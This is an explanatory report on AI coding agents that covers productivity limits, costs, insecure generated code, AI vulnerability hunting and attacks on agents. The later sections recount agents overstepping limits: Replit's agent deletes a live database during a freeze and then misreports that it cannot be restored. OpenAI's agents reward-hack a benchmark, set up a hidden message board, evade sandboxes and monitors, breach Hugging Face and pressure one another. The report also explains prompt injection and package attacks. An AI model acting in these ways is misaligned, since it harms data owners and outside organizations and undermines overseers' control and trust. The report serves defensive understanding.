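More software is reaching app stores, but there is little sign that people use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before growth accelerated in 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months than earlier months' apps had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or customers need more time to find them.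 App store data also exclude software that companies build for their own use.

### The limit set by slow stages

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, explains why a large gain in coding can produce a small gain in delivery. If coding takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

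Suppose the CSV export takes ten working days from request to release, and coding takes three of them. If an agent makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 0.3 days and the export takes 7.3, a speedup of 1.37 times. Even if coding took no time, the export would still take seven days, a speedup of 1.43 times.

At that point, the team should try to shorten the other seven days. If review accounts for two of them, cutting it to one brings the total from 7.3 days to 6.3, a bigger saving than any further improvement in coding could bring. But if a large number of agent-written changes lengthens the wait for review from two days to five, the export takes 10.3 days, slightly longer than before the team had an agent.

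Amdahl's law describes how long one change takes. Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula for how much a team produces. If one stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor

*G* = (*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives, and *ρ* measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. With *ρ* = −1, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. The best fit to the autocomplete data is *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3. This value of *ρ* corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Any elasticity below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

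Starting from the measured 228% rise in lines of code, the formula can be applied stage by stage:

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | +54% | +30% | +19% | +13% | +9% |
| Measured | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Demirer and colleagues chose two values to match five measurements, and they describe the model as highly stylized, so the close fit isn't strong proof of the theory.

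Supervised agents produced much larger gains in files, commits and pull requests than the same formula predicts, probably because agents also help with these later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. The limit on delivery can therefore rise as agents take over more stages, if people trust the results enough to spend less time on them.

### Throughput and stability

DORA, a Google research program, studies how quickly organizations deliver software and how often their changes cause problems. Its 2025 study, which Harvey (2025) summarizes in *DORA 2025*, linked AI use to faster delivery. TechTarget reports that earlier DORA research had linked it to slower delivery. Harvey told TechTarget that throughput usually improves before stability does because there is always pressure to move faster.

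Stability doesn't seem to have caught up yet. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game (2026)*, a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI, cites a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These figures need caution because they probably come from different data. They could describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half, which doesn't fit the post's account of teams getting more done.

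The post also describes DORA's financial model, in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. The number of changes usually rises too. At these rates, a team that goes from 100 releases a month to 130 would go from 5 failures to 7.8, an increase of 56%. If each failure takes two days to repair, the team spends almost six more days a month on repairs, which it should subtract from the time that agents save.

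### What an accepted change costs

Companies used to pay mainly a fixed fee per developer for AI coding tools. Bhati describes a shift toward charges based on use, including the use of tokens, tools, sandboxes and computing for continuous integration. The FinOps Foundation, an organization for people who manage technology spending, found that 98% of the practitioners it surveyed now manage AI costs, up from 31% two years earlier.

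Token price is a poor predictor of total cost. Bhati cites research showing that token use varied between programming languages even for problems of similar difficulty, partly because agents wrote code that wouldn't compile or kept revising solutions that already passed. The harness also affects cost. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 solved about as many tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code as with a newer one, but the cost differed.

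A better measure is the cost per accepted change:

cost per accepted change = (tokens + computing for tests + review) / share accepted + later repairs

The costs in parentheses are per attempt, so the formula also charges accepted changes for the work that went into rejected ones. Here is an invented comparison of two models, in which every attempt gets half an hour of review at $100 an hour:

| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
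|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $1 | $10 |
| Computing for tests | $1 | $1 |
| Review | $50 | $50 |
| Share accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Cost before release | $130 | $87 |
| Average later repairs | $60 | $60 |
| Cost per accepted change | $190 | $147 |

The model with ten times the token cost is cheaper overall because it wastes less of the reviewers' time. But if automatic tests reject most of the other model's bad attempts before a person sees them, that model may be the better choice, since four attempts cost only $8 in tokens and computing.

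Bhati proposes an even stricter unit, the production-qualified change, which counts only after it has passed the relevant checks for review, testing, security, deployment and operation. This would prevent a team from reporting a change as cheap when it later causes an expensive incident, but the team may have to wait weeks to learn a change's true cost.

For some work, computing costs more than review. METR (2026) proposes comparing agents with people by what each achieves on the same budget, counting both labor and computing. In frontier AI research, the computing for experiments is a substantial share of the cost, so an agent that needs fewer experiments could be worth a high price per token. METR's method suits problems where more work brings steady improvement, and it leaves out the gains from people and agents working together.

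Gartner, a market research firm, forecasts that AI coding costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Bhati attributes this to growing token use and usage-based pricing, and warns against treating it as inevitable. A salary of $150,000 is $600 per working day. The most expensive model in the SWE-Clar experiments cost $5.39 per job, so a developer would have to start about 111 such jobs a day to spend that much.

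Large teams of agents can cost far more. At list prices, the output of the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost about $80,000 for little more than a day's work. Gartner's forecast is therefore plausible for companies that keep many agents running all day, but much less plausible for a developer who supervises one or two. Spending more than a developer's salary on agents could still be worthwhile if one developer with agents delivers as much finished software as three without them.

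## Finding, fixing and introducing security flaws

An agent's change can be cheap, pass every test and still give private data to the wrong people. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. This function from the invoice application has one:

```python
def export_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    return to_csv(invoice)
```

The function never checks whether the user is allowed to see the invoice, so any customer with an account can download anyone else's invoices. A permission check before the last line would fix this. Tests in which customers download their own invoices pass with or without that check.

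Agents write flaws like this one, and they have also become very good at finding them in existing code.

### How often working code is insecure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each flaw (a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project) and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

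Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt an import service and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a library's default settings instead of the safe ones.

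Insecure code should be much less common in everyday work than on these tasks, because every task comes from a place where the original code had a vulnerability, and the selection favored large fixes in large projects. Agents also do far better on short tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) used 119 tasks that typically need about ten lines of code. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and a prompt about security wrote working, secure code roughly 86% of the time.

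It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved, because most studies use different tasks. Shafique and colleagues cite an early study of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of the generated code was vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of agents' working code. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 72%, but the later tasks may be harder.

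Models seem to have improved much more at writing code that works than at writing code that is secure. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), from the security company Veracode, found that models passed 56% of security tests on average, almost the same as when Veracode ran the test a year earlier. The best model passed 68%. Veracode sells tools for this problem, and it tested models without a harness. But *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a harness didn't reliably help when the agent had only a written description to work from.

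The agents' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. Across the six agents, Wu and colleagues found that 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure code when the risk was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for exposing private information. A careful programmer checks the length of a list out of habit, but deciding who may see an invoice requires knowing the company's rules.

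Comparisons with human programmers give mixed results. Bhati reports that agent-written code in the first SWE-chat dataset had more vulnerabilities than human-written code. In the fuzzing study by Shafique and colleagues, agent-written Linux utilities had fewer memory errors than the human versions, but the agents followed an unusually strict process.

### Reminders, and bad examples nearby

Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional:

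| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

That is a large gain for one sentence, although most of the code was still insecure or didn't work. The reminder barely helped with information exposure. For the invoice export, specifying who may download what would probably help more than a general request for security.

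Security advice can also lead a model to write code that breaks features. Al Mamun and Uddin gave a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, descriptions of relevant flaws before it wrote a function that stores web request settings. The model added a check that blocked the attack, but in four of five versions the check also rejected valid lists of languages.

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that involved filling in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and unsafe in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the known attack 91% of the time when the similar code was safe, but only 42% of the time when it was unsafe. The average gap across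 five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points.

The researchers chose projects that contained very similar code, so the gap should usually be smaller in other projects. In a second experiment, the agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of working, secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened the effect, and warning them about bugs in existing code reduced it but didn't remove it.

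When Sun and colleagues later asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate security review therefore seems worthwhile even with the same model. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be faulty, so they didn't measure false alarms. A team should also fix an old flaw before asking an agent to build something similar. Otherwise, an agent adding the CSV export might copy an old download page that has no permission check.

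GitHub, where much of this code arrives, now runs some security checks automatically. According to Bhati, in 2026 it extended checks on its own coding agent to agents from other companies. Before an agent's pull request is final, GitHub does three things:

- It runs CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns.
- It compares the libraries the change uses with a list of known vulnerabilities.
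- It looks for passwords and keys left in the code.

GitHub says the earlier version had stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025. That is few for a platform of its size, although the earlier checks covered only GitHub's own agent. These tools can recognize a password in a file, but they have no information about which customers may see which invoices.

### From a suspicion to a patch

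Agents that look for vulnerabilities follow roughly the same steps as a human researcher. With the invoice application, the process might go like this:

1. **Search.** The agent lists what the application has to protect and picks the files most likely to matter, such as those that handle downloads.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** It notices that the invoice page checks permissions and `export_invoice` doesn't, and suspects that customers can download one another's invoices.
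3. **Confirm.** In a sandbox, it creates two test customers and checks whether one can download the other's invoice.
4. **Patch.** It adds the missing check.
5. **Test.** It repeats step 3, which should now fail, and runs the whole test suite to make sure customers can still download their own invoices.
6. **Report.** It describes the flaw, the evidence and the patch to the people responsible for the code, who decide whether to accept the fix.

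*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did the first three steps. The model scored every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and ran the program to check suspected bugs. A final agent discarded minor findings before people checked the most serious ones.

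Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm, because a standard tool detects them as the program runs. When an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used this kind of check on Firefox, all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported were real. A suspected permission flaw is harder to confirm, because someone has to know the intended rule, such as whether customers from the same company may see one another's invoices.

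### Four efforts to find and fix flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, ended in August 2025. Seven finalists entered systems that found and patched flaws without human help. The organizers had planted the flaws in real open-source programs, so they could count how many the systems missed.

DARPA reported that the teams together found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 54 found out of 70, which is 77%. The higher figure apparently comes from dividing 54 by the 63 challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The teams patched 68% of the flaws if the total is 63, or 61% if it is 70. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that finalists found another 83 in follow-up work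 that ended in March 2026.

Google's Big Sleep agent looks for unknown security flaws, and its CodeMender agent writes patches. Some of these patches rewrite existing code to rule out a whole type of flaw. Google's researchers review CodeMender's patches before sending them to a project.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Codex Security, an agent that covers most of the process of finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* explains that the agent first writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. The customer can correct the threat model, for example by adding a rule about who may see an invoice.

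In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software for security flaws.

The published results are hard to compare because each effort counts different things. A dash marks a missing figure:

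| Effort | Flaws found | False alarms | Patches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 54 planted, 18 real | Over 90% accuracy for the runner-up | 43 for planted flaws, 11 for real ones | About $152 per successful task |
| Google, early results from 2025 | 20 by Big Sleep | — | 72 from CodeMender accepted | — |
| Codex Security, 30 days to March 2026 | 792 critical, 10,561 high-severity | More than halved during testing | — | — |
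| Anthropic's open-source search, to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 5.8% of 6,376 reviewed | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws fixed | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs on one operating system |

The accuracy figure for the runner-up comes from its maker, Trail of Bits (2025). OpenAI's reduction in false alarms is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. The $20,000 search of the OpenBSD operating system produced several dozen findings, so each cost a few hundred dollars before any human review.

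Anthropic's low reported rate of false alarms has drawn criticism. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings to be real, but the Anthropic (2026) dashboard counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't plan to fix it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cites the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but they show that one project's results can differ greatly from the overall rate.

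The model's severity ratings are more doubtful. Carlini and colleagues report that contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating for 89% of 198 findings. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, found that the model rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while the projects' maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same set. Maintainers know better how people use their software, so the early headline counts of serious flaws were probably too high.

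### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

About 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November had a fix. About 28,000 more candidates were still awaiting review or reporting. The backlog is also growing. Between Garrity's September count and November 2, the number of candidates rose by about 11,800 and the number of fixes by 208.

Reports went to 680 projects, which received an average of 7.5 each. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Patching 7.5 such flaws one at a time would take a maintainer 15 weeks, slightly longer than the 90 days researchers usually wait before disclosing a flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports. OpenAI also heard complaints about this flood.

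Organizations with paid staff do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't need to persuade a volunteer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which may help volunteers as well. But credits pay for more AI work, and the main shortage is of people who can judge a patch.

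### The same skill in an attacker's hands

An attacker can use the first three steps of the process just as well as a defender. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work, and the same improvements help it both patch and exploit flaws. In one test on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

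This is Anthropic's reason for restricting access. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but by late 2026 the newest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, was still available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Since August, business customers have also been able to scan their code with Mythos through a tool that returns findings and suggested patches but doesn't let them instruct the model directly. This is a sensible compromise, because a company can fix its permission check without anyone getting a general hacking tool.

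Restricting access to models has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Outsiders also find it hard to check what a restricted model can do. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. The strongest benchmark results Anthropic cites are for exploiting flaws rather than finding them, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Safety filters on public models can also interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic's filters blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

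Companies that publish their models' weights can't limit access to vetted users, because anyone can download and run the model. They could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. But if most of a model's skill at cyberattacks comes from general coding ability, as Anthropic found with Mythos, that would probably remove only part of the skill.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, they know what it is supposed to do, and one fix can protect every user. Carlini and colleagues compare the arrival of AI tools with that of fuzzers, which people also feared would help attackers but which became a standard defensive tool. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage for a while.

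Attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, and they don't have to write a patch, test it or wait for a maintainer. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch can even help attackers by showing where the flaw was, and that they target systems that haven't installed it yet. If a model can turn a patch into an attack within hours, a hospital that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of that month.

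The balance between attackers and defenders depends more on how fast fixes reach users than on which side finds more flaws. A browser with paid engineers and automatic updates will probably become safer. An old library with one volunteer maintainer may become more dangerous, especially inside devices that nobody updates.

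## Attacks on coding agents and actions beyond their authority

A coding agent can cause a breach even if the invoice application it is working on has no security flaws. The agent has a shell, so it can run any command its account allows. It often holds credentials, the passwords and keys for the repository, the cloud servers or the database. It may also have internet access to read documentation and download packages (ready-made code that other people publish).

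Human programmers have all of this too, but an agent can take hundreds of actions an hour with nobody watching, and it acts on text from strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and package instructions.

An outside attacker can plant text or code that makes a coding agent work against its user. An agent can also overreach, going beyond its task without any attacker involved. A filter that removes suspicious text from bug reports may stop an attack, but it won't stop an agent that deletes a database while trying to fix a bug.

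### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, a stranger might file a bug report about an application's CSV export and add a paragraph telling AI agents to include the application's settings file, which contains the database password, in their reply. A developer would find the request suspicious, but an agent might comply.

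The harness puts the user's request and the bug report into the same context window, and the model processes both as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the user's words priority, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equally reliable defense, because an agent can't fix a bug unless the bug report influences what it does.

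Models have become better at resisting these attacks, but attackers are still more likely to succeed if they keep trying. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a set of strong attacks designed by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rose to about 34% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can post the same text in thousands of places with little effort.

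The programmer Simon Willison points out that stealing data this way requires access to private data, exposure to strangers' text, and a way to send information out. A team can therefore let one agent sort public bug reports without access to any secrets, and have another agent with more access work only on reports that a person has read. This prevents theft by the first agent, but an agent that can't send anything out can still delete files.

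### Tampered and invented packages

The invoice application may depend on hundreds of packages, and installing one can run its code immediately with the agent's permissions. In a software supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into a package that others trust. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malicious code looked for AI coding tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for files worth stealing.

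Models also invent plausible package names. An agent might try to install `invoice-csv-tools`, for example. If no such package exists, the installation fails and does little harm. But an attacker who notices that models keep suggesting the name can publish a malicious package under it, and the next agent to try that name will install it.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats, so an attacker could predict them. The models are now old, and they couldn't look anything up. A current agent can check whether a package exists, but that doesn't help once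 an attacker has published a package under the invented name.

Teams can restrict agents to an approved list of packages and pin each package to an exact version. They can also wait a few days before adopting a new version, which gives others time to discover tampering but delays security fixes.

### Replit's agent deletes a database

The best-known case of overreach in ordinary software work happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

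The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a plan mode.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete everything. If the agent had been working in a separate development database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

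### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

A much larger case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server that was connected to the internet.

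According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had already begun misusing that server in May, leaving files on it as messages to one another and making it send internet requests for them. The server failed under the load on July 4. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, but by July 8 agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.

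Some agents then looked for ExploitGym solutions at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found 14 working credentials that people had accidentally published and used them with previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers. They also took a limited amount of private data. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

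The agents were trying to cheat on their tests, a form of reward hacking. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the hidden text by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent obtained it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

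The incident also shows that overreach can be hard to distinguish from an attack. One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can manipulate one another. The message could work like a prompt injection, even though no outsider planted it.

These conditions were unusual because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and asked them to break into software, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. An agent asked to add a CSV export has much less reason to look for security flaws. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset. Many companies give their coding agents the same kind of package server.

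Afterward, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and strengthened its sandboxes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company removed shared services that agents might exploit, reduced permanent access rights, and extended its monitoring to more training and testing.

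Anthropic and Meta have also been affected. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and Meta blamed a configuration error by an independent testing company.

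### The pause of September 20 to October 1

OpenAI's new controls failed within about a month. On September 20, a research model was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The model could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and found a way to use it to send questions to a public chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, was based on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

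OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated the cause and blocked the route in two independent layers of the system. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November.

OpenAI now also has a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If the central system fails, frontier models' output stops too. The system should prevent a repeat of the failed shutdown. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program gives the order, so a slow decision could still leave an agent running for hours.

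The September incident did far less damage than the one in July, and monitoring caught it within minutes instead of weeks. It is still worrying that an agent found a gap so soon after the company had strengthened its controls.

### A model that did more than users asked

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model showed high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

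The earlier GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its authorized target in OpenAI's hacking tests, so a company can't assume that the next version of a model will respect limits as well as the last one did. Unauthorized actions and incomplete summaries also make each other worse. If an agent changes a billing table without permission and leaves that out of its summary, the user may not find out until customers complain.

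Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to exceed its authority. In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behavior in an internal model designed to work for very long periods. The company's existing tests had missed this behavior, so it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access. It could do this because only a limited group had been using the model, under monitoring.

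### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox limits the damage from both attacks and overreach. If an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the team can discard the sandbox and start again. Sandboxes take extra work to set up and are less convenient, since an agent without internet access can't read current documentation or test a live payment service. OpenAI says its stronger isolation brought great cost and delays to its research.

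Sandboxes tend to fail at the openings that agents need for their work. In July the opening was a package server, and in September a DNS resolver. The isolation itself can also fail. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own defenses. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers with extra protection), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Few software teams have the resources to test a sandbox this thoroughly, though most also don't train models to break into software.

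Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For the CSV export, the agent needs the code and some invented invoices, but not the live database. Withholding the database would have protected Lemkin's data whatever the agent did. But someone has to work out the right permissions for each task, and users are tempted to grant an agent full access when it keeps hitting limits. An agent can also misuse the access its task requires. For example, an agent that can edit the export code can also remove the permission check in that code.

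Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works. If the agent's key to the repository expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. The credentials that OpenAI's agents found on the internet worked because nobody had canceled them. Short-lived keys require a service that issues new ones, and a long task may stop halfway if a renewal fails. The renewal system can also become a target. In June, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials. Short lifetimes also don't stop an agent with a valid key from deleting a database, which takes seconds.

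### Asking a person first

Many harnesses require the user's approval before a risky action. This can stop both an injected command and the agent's own mistake, but it takes the user's time and attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each request for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes a day, and the user sees a dangerous one about every two working weeks. After approving a thousand harmless requests, many people will approve the next one without reading it.

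Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. The requests therefore rarely changed what the agent did, though users may still have read them, since most requests are probably harmless. Even careful reading may not catch a harmful request, because a command that runs a script called `cleanup` looks harmless unless the user opens the script.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic found in its own use that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent could act freely within the sandbox's limits. A second model can also screen actions. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. The reviewing model doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge an action, and an injected instruction might mislead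 it as well as the agent.

A team could then save its attention for actions that are hard to undo. For the invoice application, the rules might be:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Edit code and run tests | Allowed in the sandbox |
| Install a package | Allowed if it is on the approved list. A person checks any other |
| Open a web page | Allowed for listed documentation sites |
| Read real customers' invoices | Blocked |
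| Release a new version | A person approves after review |
| Delete or restructure live data | A person approves the exact command after making a backup |

The harness or the server has to enforce these rules. If they exist only in the project's instruction file, an agent can ignore them, as Replit's agent ignored the freeze.

### Noticing and undoing damage

Logs record what an agent did, so people or monitoring programs can stop it early and work out what needs repair. The logs are more reliable than the agent's own account, which was wrong in the Replit case. The team should store them where the agent can't edit them.

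Checking logs thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Its system starts with quick checks of a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower, more capable reviewers. A small team can't copy this, but it can set an alert for a few events that should never happen, such as an agent trying to open the live database.

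Logs don't help if nobody reads them or if the warning doesn't reach the right person. Before July, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, but the leaders handling it didn't know how significant the team's observation was. The agents continued for another two weeks.

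Backups let a team recover from deletion, whether an attacker or a mistake caused it. They require storage and some regular testing, since a team that doesn't test its backups may discover during an emergency that they don't work. If the invoice application makes a backup every night and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company still loses a day of invoices. It loses everything if the agent also uses its credentials to delete the backups, so the backups need a separate account that the agent can't use.

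Restoring a backup also can't undo actions outside the database. If an agent emails 10,000 customers the wrong bill or publishes their invoices, the company can correct its records, but it can't take back the emails or the files that strangers have downloaded.

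## Measuring how long a task agents can complete

Limits on an agent's access matter more the longer it works alone, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A team deciding how much to delegate at once therefore needs to know roughly how long a task an agent can finish. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

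### How METR estimates a time horizon

Until November 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest less than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The method has three steps:

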